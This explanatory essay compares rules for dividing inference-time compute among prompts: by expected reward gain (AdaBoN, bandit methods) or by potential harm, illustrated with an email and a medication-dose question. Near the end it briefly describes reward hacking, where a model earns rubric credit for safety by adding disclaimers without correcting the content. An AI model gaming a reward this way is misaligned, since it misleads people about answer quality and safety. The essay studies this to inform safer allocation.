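# Should inference-time safety compute follow estimated harm or estimated reward gain?

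## What is being divided, and between whom

Inference-time compute is the computation that a trained language model uses while it answers a prompt. Operators can use more of it to improve answers by generating several candidates and keeping the best, letting the model reason longer before it replies, or having a second model check the draft. Researchers call this test-time alignment when the extra computation steers answers towards what people prefer or consider safe without changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training).

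Computing hardware is limited, so an operator with many prompts waiting needs a rule for which ones get more compute. Some proposed rules allocate it by the expected gain in a score of answer quality, and others by the harm a bad answer could do. The two kinds of rule can favor different prompts, which usually come from different people.

### Samples and scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the text so far, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Each pick affects the ones after it, so a second run on the same prompt usually produces a different answer, sometimes in substance as well as wording. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, point out that the same model can answer one question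 both correctly and incorrectly. A single answer is therefore a noisy sign of what the model can do. They instead measure p, the share of the model's answers that would be correct over an unlimited number of draws. Among questions where one sampled answer was wrong, they found values of p from 0 to 1.

To keep the best of several answers, the operator needs something to rank them. That is the job of a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes the standard way to train one. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Training then adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the formula

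P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

fits those choices as well as possible. Equal scores mean even odds. A gap of one point means that a judge prefers the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a gap of three points about 95%.

Only the gap matters in this formula, and it measures how predictable the preference is, not how much is at stake. A one-point gap gives a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whether the choice is between two versions of an email or two answers about a medicine. Safety can still affect the score, because people may prefer the safer answer, but it is only one of several things that shape their preference. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) lists harmlessness among the properties that reward models typically favour, along with helpfulness, coherence, relevance and fluidity.

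Best-of-N draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. The model itself does not change, which is why *RewardBench 2* (2025) classes best-of-N as an inference-time method and not as a form of training. Lambert notes that chat products often use related techniques in their "Pro" tiers, and gives a toy table of scores that shows why extra draws help much more on some prompts than on others. On one prompt the four answers score 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so the three draws after the first add nothing. On another they score 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so stopping after one draw would return an answer that scores 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the reward model cannot tell good answers from bad, more draws only give it more chances to pick wrongly.

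Returns also shrink as draws accumulate. Suppose the reward model always recognises an acceptable answer and each draw is acceptable with probability p. The chance of at least one acceptable answer in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so the next draw adds p(1 − p)^k. With p at 0.5, the first draw adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the fifth about 0.03. With p at 0.05, the first draw adds 0.05 and the fifth 0.04, so by the fifth draw the harder prompt gains more. No draw helps at p = 0, and only the first helps at p = 1. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes the same pattern in reasoning tasks, where a sample's value falls as samples accumulate and differs sharply from question to question.

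Extra draws are the easiest form of compute to count, but He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, also mention longer reasoning, a verifier that checks the work, and a switch to a stronger model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared strategies on eight open models and four reasoning datasets, generating more than thirty billion tokens, and none was best across all of them. The operator faces the same kind of division problem whichever form of compute they use.

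### One budget, many prompts

Suppose K prompts are waiting and the operator has enough compute for BK draws, an average of B per prompt. An allocation assigns each prompt a number of draws, with a total of at most BK. The uniform allocation gives every prompt B draws. Raman and colleagues look for the allocation that maximizes the expected sum of each prompt's best score. They observe that uniform allocation offers the best worst-case guarantee when the operator must fix every number in advance. To improve on that guarantee, the operator has to look at some results first.

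Their illustration has two prompts and a budget of 50 draws. An acceptable answer scores 1 and any other answer scores 0. Each draw has a 95% chance of producing an acceptable answer on the easy prompt and a 5% chance on the hard one. Uniform allocation, with 25 draws per prompt, yields 1.72 acceptable answers on average out of a possible two. If the operator instead starts with ten draws on each prompt (called pilot samples from here on) and then gives the remaining thirty to whichever prompt still has no acceptable answer, the expected total rises to 1.87. Almost all of the improvement comes from moving fifteen draws from the easy prompt to the hard one. The AdaBoN algorithm extends this idea to scores that can take any value.

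Nobody loses in that example, since ten draws are practically enough to settle the easy prompt. With two hard prompts, every draw that goes to one is a draw the other could have used. According to *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a paper on serving single requests quickly, adaptive methods such as AdaBoN gain from this kind of transfer by spreading one budget over many prompts. Given a single prompt, AdaBoN has no other prompt to shift draws to. It still spends the full budget, but in two rounds where ordinary best-of-N needs one, so it takes twice as long.

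Where the model runs determines whose prompts gain compute and whose lose it. Raman and colleagues consider a small model on a personal device, with few prompts and plenty of compute for each. All the prompts there belong to the owner, who gains on one and loses on another. On a company's servers, the prompts come from strangers and vary widely. *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, an article from the United Nations University, reports that 24% of messages are about writing. Two-thirds of those writing tasks involve changing text the user supplied, and a typical request is to make an email more formal. More than 40 million people a day also ask ChatGPT for health information, as OpenAI told the news site Axios for *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026), and health care accounts for over 5% of messages. *How people use Copilot for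 Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) examined a sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's assistant and found that 6.8% of those about symptoms concerned the safety, side effects and interactions of medication.

### An email and a drug dose

Here is an example of each sort of prompt. One person wants an email to a landlord made more formal. Another asks whether their mother should take a lower dose of one of her tablets now that her kidney function has declined. People often ask on someone else's behalf, as they did in one in seven of the conversations about symptoms and conditions that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied.

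Chatbots have had trouble with such dose questions. Barbonus, Sultzer and Bertsche (2026), in *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, asked four chatbots whether the doses on 100 geriatric patients' medication lists suited each patient's kidney function, and scored 1,600 answers. For three of the four chatbots, quality fell and possible harm rose as kidney function got worse. The answers date from October 2024, so the models are old, and the possible harm was mild on average even in the worst group. Still, a dosing error can harm a patient in a way that a stiff phrase in a letter does not.

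The harm weight expresses that difference as a number for how bad a failure on a given prompt would be. It depends on the prompt and how the answer will be used, not on how likely the model is to fail. For software tasks, He et al. use a scale on which a documentation error scores 0, a contained malfunction such as a wrong return value scores 1, and a faulty database migration that corrupts records scores 2. In *First, do NOHARM*, a medical benchmark built on real requests from physicians to specialists, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had three physicians rate each possible recommendation, and gave mild, moderate and severe errors increasing weights. Depending on the model, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases carried potential for severe harm.

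Marginal gain is how much one more unit of compute on a prompt is expected to improve the reward or the probability of an acceptable answer. The figures below are invented and measure gain as the increase in that probability.

| | Email | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an acceptable answer now | 60% | 90% |
| Chance after one more unit of compute | 80% | 95% |
| Marginal gain | 0.20 | 0.05 |
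| Harm weight | 1 | 10 |
| Harm weight × marginal gain | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The reward-gain rule gives the next unit of compute to the prompt with the largest expected increase in reward, here the email. The harm-only rule gives it to the prompt with the largest harm weight, the dose question. The harm-times-gain rule multiplies each prompt's harm weight by its expected increase in reward and gives the compute to the prompt with the largest product, which with these figures is also the dose question.

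So the reward-gain rule and the harm-only rule disagree even when every estimate is correct. The reward-gain rule does well by its own measure, since a unit of compute produces four times as many additional acceptable answers on the email as on the dose. Its critics object to this measure because it counts a bad email and a bad dose as one failure each.

The harm-only rule has the opposite weakness, because it can direct compute to a question where more compute does very little. Suppose the daughter or son never mentions the mother's kidney test result. Every sampled answer then rests on a guess about her kidney function, and another unit of compute might raise the chance of an acceptable answer by only 0.01. The product of harm and gain drops to 0.10, so the harm-times-gain rule switches to the email, while the harm-only rule stays with the dose question.

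He and colleagues show that if every upgrade uses the same amount of compute, ranking by harm times gain minimises failures weighted by harm. But this rule depends on the sizes of both estimates, not just their order. In the table, the dose question wins only while one bad dose answer counts for more than four bad emails. With weights of 1 and 2, the email would win by 0.20 to 0.10. The harm-only rule uses only the order of the weights, so it would put the dose first either way. Marginal gain is also hard to estimate. He and colleagues could not predict it reliably from the text of a task, and the scheduler they propose for actual use ranks by harm alone. Raman and colleagues estimate it from pilot samples, which use part of the budget and can mislead. Much of the disagreement between the rules is about which of the two numbers an operator can know in time.

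### The precedent in medicine

Medical statisticians have argued over a similar choice since the 1930s. In most randomized clinical trials, each patient's chance of receiving each treatment is fixed throughout the trial. Under response-adaptive randomization, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the chances change as patients' results come in. If the new drug does well among the first patients, later patients may be more likely to receive it. The purpose may be to treat more of the trial's own patients well, or to make a particular comparison between treatments more precise. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, a review by Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), quotes verdicts that are hard to reconcile. One statistician advises anybody offered such a design to "Just Say No", while others write that the best designs often beat equal allocation on both statistical efficiency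 and ethics.

The dispute bears on inference-time compute because both cases involve allocating a scarce resource based on uncertain early estimates, and people bear the consequences. A trial may shift patients towards a treatment after a lucky run of early recoveries, just as an operator may shift compute away from a prompt after a few misleadingly high pilot scores. The two cases are also related mathematically. Thompson's method, now called Thompson sampling, is popular in machine learning for bandit problems, in which a system must divide its tries among options while still learning how much reward each one gives. *Batch-Paced* (2026) notes that researchers have already framed the allocation of compute across queries as a bandit problem.

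Pilot sampling differs from a clinical trial in two ways. Early patients in a trial receive a real treatment and live with the outcome, whereas an operator can discard a poor pilot answer before anyone reads it, so experimenting on a prompt risks much less harm. But researchers can use one patient's result to help predict how the same drug will work in the next, while an operator learns almost nothing about a question on kidney function from ten drafts of an email. An operator who relies on pilot samples alone therefore has to learn about each prompt nearly from scratch, from the few samples the budget allows.

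## How allocation by expected reward gain works

AdaBoN, which Raman and colleagues built around pilot samples, applies the reward-gain rule to a batch of prompts that have all arrived before it starts. It works with any language model and reward model and needs no training of its own. If prompt i receives aᵢ draws, and Rᵢ₁, Rᵢ₂ and so on are the scores of its answers, the aim is to choose the aᵢ that maximise

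Σᵢ E[max(Rᵢ₁, …, Rᵢₐᵢ)], with a₁ + … + a_K ≤ BK.

Each prompt contributes the expected score of its best answer, and all prompts count equally.

### From pilot samples to a final allocation

AdaBoN first draws and scores d pilot answers for every prompt, which uses dK of the BK draws. The pilot answers remain candidates for the final answer.

AdaBoN next estimates how likely each possible score is, including scores higher than any pilot reached. It uses kernel density estimation, which centres a small bell curve on each pilot score and averages the curves. By a standard formula, each curve's width is the standard deviation of the pilot scores times d^(−1/5), where d is the number of pilots (the paper prints the exponent without its minus sign). With 90 pilots, the width is about 0.4 standard deviations. Raman and colleagues chose this method after plotting the scores for many prompts and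 finding that the distributions were mostly smooth with few peaks, and that some were lopsided.

With that estimate, the algorithm can simulate the scores of further answers without running the language model. It simulates each score by picking a pilot score at random and adding bell-curve noise. To value j more draws on a prompt, it simulates j scores and takes the highest of these and the real pilot scores. It repeats this 1,024 times and averages the results. The increase in this average from j to j + 1 draws is the marginal gain of one more draw.

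In the last step, AdaBoN greedily gives one draw to the prompt with the largest marginal gain, lowers that prompt's gain to the value for its next draw, and repeats until the budget runs out. Then it generates all the remaining answers together. Estimating the gains and dividing the budget took 0.08 seconds per batch on average, while generating the answers took minutes. An algorithm that updated its estimates after every answer could allocate the budget better, but it would have to wait for each answer before requesting the next. AdaBoN uses only two rounds to avoid that delay.

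The earlier example, with one prompt that succeeds on 95% of draws and one that succeeds on 5%, shows which prompt benefits. The last row of the table gives the best fixed split for an operator who knew both success rates from the start.

| Way of dividing 50 draws | Easy prompt | Hard prompt | Expected acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 25 | 25 | 1.72 |
| Ten pilots each, then the rest to a prompt with no success | 10 | 40 if its pilots fail | 1.87 |
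| Both success rates known | 2 | 48 | 1.91 |

In this example, the reward-gain rule raises the harder prompt's chance of an acceptable answer from 72% to 87%, while the easy prompt loses practically nothing. Learning the rates from pilots yields 0.04 fewer acceptable answers than knowing them. The preference for the hard prompt depends on the budget, though. With only one draw, the rule would choose the easy prompt, where the draw adds 0.95 acceptable answers instead of 0.05. The rule also matters less when the budget is very large. If every draw count in the example doubles, equal division yields 1.92 acceptable answers and the pilot method yields 1.98.

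### Why taking the largest gain first is optimal

Greedy choices can go badly wrong when the gain from each additional unit of compute does not shrink. Suppose one more unit did nothing for a prompt but two more solved it. A greedy rule would calculate a gain of zero for the first unit and never allocate the second.

In best-of-N sampling, the expected gain from another draw never grows as draws accumulate. Let M be the best score so far and X the score of a new draw. The draw improves the result by X − M if X is higher than M, and by nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is E[max(X − M, 0)]. This gain can't grow because M never falls. Raman and colleagues prove the result for any score distribution with a finite average.

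If the gains from every possible draw on every prompt are put in one list, no allocation of T draws can do better than the sum of the T largest gains. Each prompt's gains come in descending order, so the greedy rule can collect exactly those T without having to take a smaller gain to reach a larger one. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* states the same condition as a threshold. An allocation is optimal if there is some number λ such that every extra draw it gives out has a gain of at least λ, and the next draw on any prompt would have a gain of at most λ.

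The proof applies to the true gains. AdaBoN has only estimates of them, so Raman and colleagues call the greedy step an efficient heuristic when it uses those estimates.

### How much AdaBoN improves on equal division

Raman and colleagues paired four language models with three reward models, all with around eight billion parameters, and tested the twelve pairs on 50 batches from each of three public datasets. In the main experiments, each batch had five prompts (K = 5) and an average budget of 120 draws per prompt (B = 120). Pilots used 75% of the budget, so every prompt got at least 90 draws, and 150 draws per batch were left to distribute among the prompts. They also tried pilot shares from 60% to 80%, but tuning the share for each pair barely improved the results.

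Their main measure is the batch win rate, the probability that AdaBoN's total reward beats that of equal division on the same budget, with a tie counting as half a win. On AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions, the median win rate across batches ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 depending on the pair. For every pair, at least 76% of batches were above 0.50, and a few reached about 0.70. The advantage is consistent but modest, since even at 0.62, equal division still has a win rate of 0.38. The win rate also doesn't measure the size of the improvement, and a batch's total can rise while one of its prompts gets a worse answer.

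Win rates were higher with larger batches. For Qwen2.5-7B with the reward model RM-Mistral, the median win rate rose from 0.56 with three prompts to 0.74 with twenty. A larger batch has more prompts where a spare draw might help, and luck on single prompts averages out more. Some other pairs improved much less. For Gemma-7B with ArmoRM, the median rose only from 0.54 to 0.57.

Raman and colleagues also describe AdaBoN as competitive with equal division on a 20% larger budget. They compare it with equal division at every budget from 1 to 240 draws per prompt and add up the probabilities that AdaBoN at least ties. Median totals on AlpacaEval were 148 to 153, against AdaBoN's budget of 120. This measure somewhat inflates the apparent saving. With a single prompt, equal division at 120 draws would score about 131 against fresh runs of itself, because it sometimes beats much larger budgets by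 luck.

Of the three datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, which was made for research on helpful and harmless answers, has the prompts most relevant to safety. Eleven of the twelve pairs had median win rates between 0.53 and 0.61 on it. The exception, Qwen2.5-7B with ArmoRM, had a median of 0.49, and only 38% of its batches were above 0.50. This pair also had the lowest median on the other two datasets, though it tied on one of them. Raman and colleagues attribute the problem to left-skewed scores, meaning that most answers score near the top and a few score far below. Ninety draws will almost certainly include an answer near the top score, so it hardly matters which prompts get the rest. These results all measure reward, and the experiments did not check whether the chosen answers were safer.

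### Why spread is a poor stand-in for gain

A simpler rule would skip the simulation and give more draws to prompts whose pilot scores vary more. Extra draws are useless if all of a prompt's answers score the same, but if the scores vary widely, the best of many answers should score well above average.

For scores that follow a bell curve, there is good theory behind this. The expected best of n draws is then

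mean + σaₙ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and aₙ is the expected highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. For large n, aₙ is roughly √(2 ln n). Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, derive a formula of this form for image generators, where the operator divides candidates among the steps of making a single image. The algebra carries over to prompts. Since aₙ is the same for all of them, σ alone determines which prompt gains more from the same number of draws.

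At the best split, one more draw adds the same expected reward for every prompt. Under the square-root approximation, this means σᵢ / (nᵢ√(2 ln nᵢ)) is equal across prompts. The square root grows slowly, from 3.03 at 100 draws to 3.26 at 200, so nᵢ is roughly proportional to σᵢ. For two prompts with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a budget of 240 draws, the best split is about 84 and 156, while exact proportion would give 80 and 160.

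Cao and colleagues also prove that the advantage over equal division is zero when the standard deviations are equal and grows as they become more unequal with their total fixed. But the advantage is small at budgets like AdaBoN's. In the two-prompt case, the best split increases the combined gain over single draws by less than 1% relative to giving each prompt 120 draws. Going from 90 draws to 120 raises the expected best score by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which helps explain why AdaBoN's win rates are not higher.

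Raman and colleagues tested the simpler rule, which they call VarBoN. It draws the same 90 pilots per prompt and divides the remaining draws in proportion to the standard deviation of the pilot scores. On AlpacaEval, VarBoN did no better than equal division, with median win rates of 0.48 to 0.50 against it. AdaBoN beat VarBoN, with medians of 0.54 to 0.60.

The small stakes cannot be the whole explanation, because AdaBoN had the same 150 draws. VarBoN does not account for the best score already found. The formula above describes what to expect before any draws, but VarBoN applies it after 90. If a prompt's best pilot score is two standard deviations above the mean, one more draw adds 0.0085 standard deviations on average. If the best score is three standard deviations above the mean, one more draw adds 0.0004, about 22 times less. The best of 90 draws often falls in that range by luck alone,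 and the resulting difference in expected gain easily outweighs the effect of a twofold difference in spread.

Another experiment with AdaBoN supports this reading. It replaced the kernel density estimate with a bell curve, which uses only the mean and standard deviation of the pilot scores, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. This version still beat equal division on the median for all twelve AlpacaEval pairs, with win rates of 0.51 to 0.61, though usually by less than the original did. So the standard deviation is useful once the algorithm compares it with the best score so far.

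Spread also reflects unusually low rewards as much as unusually high ones. In the example with success rates of 95% and 5%, the variance of a single draw is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for both prompts. A rule that followed the true variance would treat the two prompts alike, even though after ten draws an eleventh is expected to add 0.03 on the hard prompt and practically nothing on the easy one.

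### Predicting the gain before any answer exists

AdaBoN uses three-quarters of its budget on pilot samples. *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes an older method that instead trains a small predictor to estimate the gains from the prompt alone. For each training prompt, the researchers sampled many answers (128 in the mathematics experiments) and calculated how much each further draw improved the result. The predictor learned to estimate those gains from the language model's internal state after the model had read the prompt. Once trained, the predictor needs no sample answers, and a greedy step like AdaBoN's divides the budget using its estimates. When answers either pass or fail, the predictor only has to estimate the success rate p, because all the gains can be calculated from it.

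In mathematics, the method matched equal division's success rate with 25% to 50% less compute once the budget reached about eight draws per question. Programming was harder because the model had no chance on half of the problems, and small prediction errors on those could waste many draws. If the predictor gives an impossible problem a 1% chance of success instead of 0%, the estimated gain starts at 0.01 and hardly falls as draws accumulate. A problem with a 50% success rate offers a gain of only 0.004 on its eighth draw, so the greedy rule would give the impossible problem more than 90 draws before giving the other one its eighth. At high budgets, this version did worse than equal division. Damani and colleagues fixed this by sorting prompts into bins by predicted gain and giving every prompt in a bin the same budget, so impossible and nearly impossible problems received the same number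 of draws.

Grading errors caused a related problem. The automatic math checker sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, such as −0.5 where the answer key had −1/2. Easy questions then looked unsolvable and received very few draws, until the researchers added a language model as a second checker.

The chat experiment is the closest to ordinary use. On real conversations with chatbots, the predictor saved 0% to 10% of the compute at equal reward, and perfect knowledge of the gains would have saved only 15% to 25%. When Damani and colleagues kept only the tenth of prompts with the most variable rewards and the tenth with the least, the saving rose to 25–40%. This fits the result that unequal allocation helps more when prompts differ more. The small saving on the full set suggests that an operator of a general chatbot would lose little reward by dividing compute equally. If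 so, any rule that protects dangerous prompts by staying close to an equal division would also lose little reward.

Raman and colleagues point out that the operator must retrain a trained predictor whenever the language model, the kind of prompt or the total budget changes. They did not test AdaBoN against such a predictor on the same prompts, partly because they could not find the code and partly because they calculated that their experiments would need 216,000 separate networks. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, get a predictor with less extra work. When a model trains on problems with checkable answers, the training run already produces a record of which problems it solves. They fit a small difficulty predictor to that record and reuse it to divide compute after training, which reduced compute by up to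 36.4% without loss of performance, or raised accuracy by up to 3.2% on a fixed budget.

Well-calibrated reward-model scores can also serve as estimates of success. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tests this with a process reward model, which scores the steps of an answer as well as its end. The raw scores nearly all fell in the same narrow range, so every question received about the same budget and accuracy stayed flat. After calibrating the scores to actual success rates, budgets varied and accuracy rose steadily with compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* estimates p from how much a question's pilot answers disagree. If they all agree, the question gets no more compute, even if the shared answer is wrong.

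### Many rounds, prices and waiting time

Other designs keep the reward-gain rule's goal but change when or how the operator decides. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, treat the task as a bandit problem in which each prompt is an option to try. In each round, their method draws a few answers for every open prompt, and it closes a prompt once one of its answers scores above a set threshold. On equal budgets, this raised performance by up to about 11 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems.

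The basic version does not estimate gains. It keeps sampling answers to every unsolved prompt, including those the model cannot solve, so Zuo and Zhu add a variant that favours prompts whose answers differ from one another, a sign that the model may yet find a better one. The approach also needs a reliable way to judge each answer and enough time for several rounds. A mathematics answer can be checked against an answer key, but it is much less clear what score would mean that a formal email to a landlord is good enough to stop sampling.

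*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) builds on this work and questions the value of repeating the same prompt. If the first few draws fail, the model probably has a low chance of success, and more draws from the same distribution are unlikely to help. So after a warm-up round, the method shows the model its own answers to similar questions before it retries the unsolved ones. In a small test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the model found a right answer within eight attempts on 87.9% of questions when it saw such examples and 85.9% when it didn't. The difference is small, but it shows that marginal gain depends on how the operator uses the extra compute as well as on the prompt.

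*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhai, Li et al., 2026) gives each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 samples and takes the most common answer as final. For a given penalty λ per sample, the method picks the number of samples that maximises accuracy minus λ times that number. It then adjusts λ until the average number of samples per question meets the budget. Comparing sample counts directly, rather than judging each extra sample separately, is useful because the gains from majority voting don't always shrink as samples are added. Two samples either agree or tie, so the second adds nothing by itself, but a third or fourth can change the result. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 scored 51.8% with one sample per question and 51.7% with two.

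Nobody knows in advance how accuracy will change with the number of samples, so Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the ideal allocation from easily computed features such as a question's length. Their largest reported relative improvement is 12.8%, for Qwen2.5-7B on a budget of three samples per question, where accuracy was 55.4% against 49.1% for a fixed allocation. But three samples was not one of the options, so the fixed allocation used only two, and the second did not improve accuracy. Random allocation is a fairer comparison because it averaged 2.98 samples, and it reached 51.5%. The ideal allocation gives one sample to each of the easiest questions and to each question that more compute cannot settle, and uses most of the budget on those in between. A reward-gain rule therefore does not distinguish between questions that are already settled and those that more compute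 cannot settle.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* handles single requests. It draws a first batch of answers, then draws a second only if the expected improvement exceeds the predicted penalty for the extra draws and waiting time. A slow first batch makes a second less likely, so the same prompt can receive less compute when the server is busy. In simulations with no penalty for waiting, the method matched the reward of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer draws. With perfect knowledge of each prompt's score distribution, it would have saved 25.0%, so estimation error eliminated more than half of the possible saving. In simulations with a penalty for waiting, the total saving ranged from zero to 28.2%.

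The method also measures gain differently from AdaBoN, which adds raw scores across prompts and so assumes that a point of reward is worth the same on each. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* rejects that assumption, since reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. It replaces each score with its percentile among the answers the model could give to that prompt. If the best answer so far is at percentile u (as a fraction), the expected improvement from n more draws is

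n/(n + 1) − u + uⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1).

When gain is measured in percentiles, the spread of the scores doesn't affect it. If the best answer so far is at the 90th percentile, ten more draws are expected to raise it by 3.8 percentile points on any prompt. AdaBoN would favour the prompt with the wider range of scores, but under the percentile measure, a prompt about an email and one about a drug dose have the same expected gain if their best answers are at the same percentile.

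## When reward gain misses a dangerous prompt

He and colleagues warn that a rule based only on the likelihood of failure can neglect serious failures that more compute would have prevented. A stronger claim is that the reward-gain rule gives dangerous prompts less compute than equal division would, so they get bad answers more often. Ignoring severity isn't enough to cause this, because dangerous prompts that offered the same gains as other prompts would get about an average share. In the software tasks that He and colleagues studied, the correlation between the severity of a failure and the gain from extra compute was +0.09, too small to distinguish from zero.

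The claim depends on specific ways that estimated reward gain can overlook a dangerous prompt. The pilot can miss the only safe answers, the reward scale does not measure severity, a batch total can hide one prompt's loss, and rare prompts barely affect the averages that guide tuning.

### A pilot with no safe answer

Suppose 99% of the model's answers to the question about the mother's tablets overlook her kidney function. The other 1% are safe, and the reward model would score them higher. Under AdaBoN's main settings, the question gets 90 pilot samples and competes with four other prompts for the remaining 150. The probability that none of the pilot samples is safe is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 0.405.

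| Draws after the 90 pilots | Chance of ending without a safe answer, before the pilot starts | The same chance, given that the pilot found none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.405 | 1 |
| 30 (equal division, 120 in all) | 0.299 | 0.740 |
| All 150 (240 in all) | 0.090 | 0.221 |

The middle column gives unconditional probabilities, calculated as 0.99 raised to the total number of draws. The right-hand column assumes the pilot has failed, so only the later draws count, which gives 0.99³⁰ = 0.740 and 0.99¹⁵⁰ = 0.221. Multiplying either figure by 0.405 gives the unconditional probability. Compared with equal division, stopping after a failed pilot raises the overall risk by about a third, and giving the prompt all the remaining draws would cut it by more than two-thirds.

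In the earlier example with one easy and one hard prompt, the operator sent every remaining draw to the prompt with no acceptable answer. AdaBoN can send that prompt none, because it works from the estimated distribution of scores. Suppose every unsafe answer scores 0 and every safe one scores 1. All 90 pilots then score 0, so their standard deviation is zero and the bell curves around them have no width. Every simulated answer therefore also scores 0, and the estimated gain is zero. Raman and colleagues caution, however, that their way of estimating distributions may not suit reward models with discrete scores.

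With continuous scores, AdaBoN may still give the prompt some draws, but only because another unsafe answer might score slightly higher. Suppose the scores of unsafe answers follow a bell curve, the best pilot answer is 2.5 standard deviations above their mean, and each draw has a 1% chance of producing a safe answer, which would score 6 above that mean. AdaBoN's simulated scores practically never reach 6, so it would estimate the gain from one more draw at about 0.003 standard deviations. The true gain is about 0.037, nearly all of it from the chance of a safe answer.

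A reward-gain rule given the true success rate, p, would not make this mistake. The 91st draw adds p(1 − p)⁹⁰ to the chance of success, and this gain is largest when p is 1/91, or about 1.1%. The dose question is therefore close to the ideal candidate for more draws. But a prompt that the model can never answer safely would also produce 90 failures in a row, and more draws on it would be wasted.

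Even with perfect information, it can be right to give up on a prompt if the goal is to maximise the number of successes. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, derives the best allocation for known success rates. With r = −ln(1 − p), a prompt should get

max(0, ln(r/λ)/r)

draws, where λ is smaller for larger budgets. At λ = 0.004, a prompt with a 50% success rate gets about 7 draws, one with 1% gets about 92, one with 0.5% gets about 45, and one with 0.3% gets none. The formula treats the last prompt the same way whether it concerns a letter or a medicine.

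Imperfect predictions can take attempts away from hard prompts that the model could have solved. In one test on difficult mathematics problems, Bae found that giving each unsolved problem an attempt in turn solved 91.0% of them, on a budget of 16 attempts per problem. Two policies that used a larger model's past results to predict success solved 4.2 and 10.9 percentage points fewer. Their predictions were fairly good, with a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true success rates, but they withheld attempts from the few hard problems where more attempts could still have helped. Bae tested mathematics, code and formal proofs, not safety.

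Several methods deliberately limit compute on questions that look unsolvable. Qu and colleagues assign these questions lower budgets, and Zuo and Zhu count using less compute on them as one of their method's strengths. In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) stop a model's reasoning early on such questions. They acknowledge the risk of stopping too soon and let the operator limit the error rate, but that rate gives a wrong medication dose the same weight as an arithmetic error.

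### A reward scale without severity

The reward-gain rule can favour the less serious prompt even when every estimate is correct, as in the earlier example of the email and the dose question. The email's larger gain might come only from a neater layout, while the dose question's smaller gain might come from advice to check with a pharmacist first.

Raman and colleagues say that reward scores are often meaningful only in comparison with each other, so they report win rates instead of total reward. The percentile measure described earlier would put the prompts on a common scale, but it would not account for how severe the harm could be.

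Style can greatly affect rewards. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) notes that reward models often give long answers high scores regardless of how helpful they are. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests for this problem by pairing correct and incorrect answers in every combination of three styles: plain, long, and long with formatting. A reward model that relies on style does well when the correct answer has the more elaborate style and badly when the incorrect one does. The benchmark's safety prompts include requests that a model should refuse and others it should answer.

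Some rewards even penalise caution. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) examined a reward that predicts user satisfaction. In its experiments, refusals and cautious phrases such as "before making" lowered the reward in every setting. Referring the user to a professional also lowered it in two settings, and asking the user a question raised it in the same two. For the dose question, a referral to a pharmacist may well be the safest answer. AdaBoN uses different reward models, which may give harmlessness more weight.

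Rewards based on rubrics, or lists of criteria, have a related weakness. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the rubrics it analysed put most of their weight on what an answer should contain. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder. An answer can therefore earn credit for safety by adding a standard disclaimer, and extra samples may improve the disclaimer without correcting the dose.

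### Losses that averages hide

If AdaBoN raised the scores of four prompts in a batch by 0.2 each and lowered the fifth prompt's score by 0.5, compared with equal division, the total would rise by 0.3. The batch would count as a win even if the fifth prompt were the dose question.

If ties are rare, the best of 90 draws beats the best of 120 fresh draws on the same prompt 43% of the time (90/210). A prompt that always got only its 90 pilot draws would therefore do worse 57% of the time than with the 120 draws it would get under equal division. A prompt that always got the remaining 150 draws as well would do better than under equal division 67% of the time.

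*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) studies diffusion models, the type behind many image generators, and makes the general point that good average performance does not rule out very bad individual outcomes. Its method adds conditional value-at-risk, the average loss among outcomes worse than a chosen threshold, to the usual average. A similar measure for a batch of prompts would give more weight to the worst scores, but those could belong to clumsy emails unless the measure also reflected harm.

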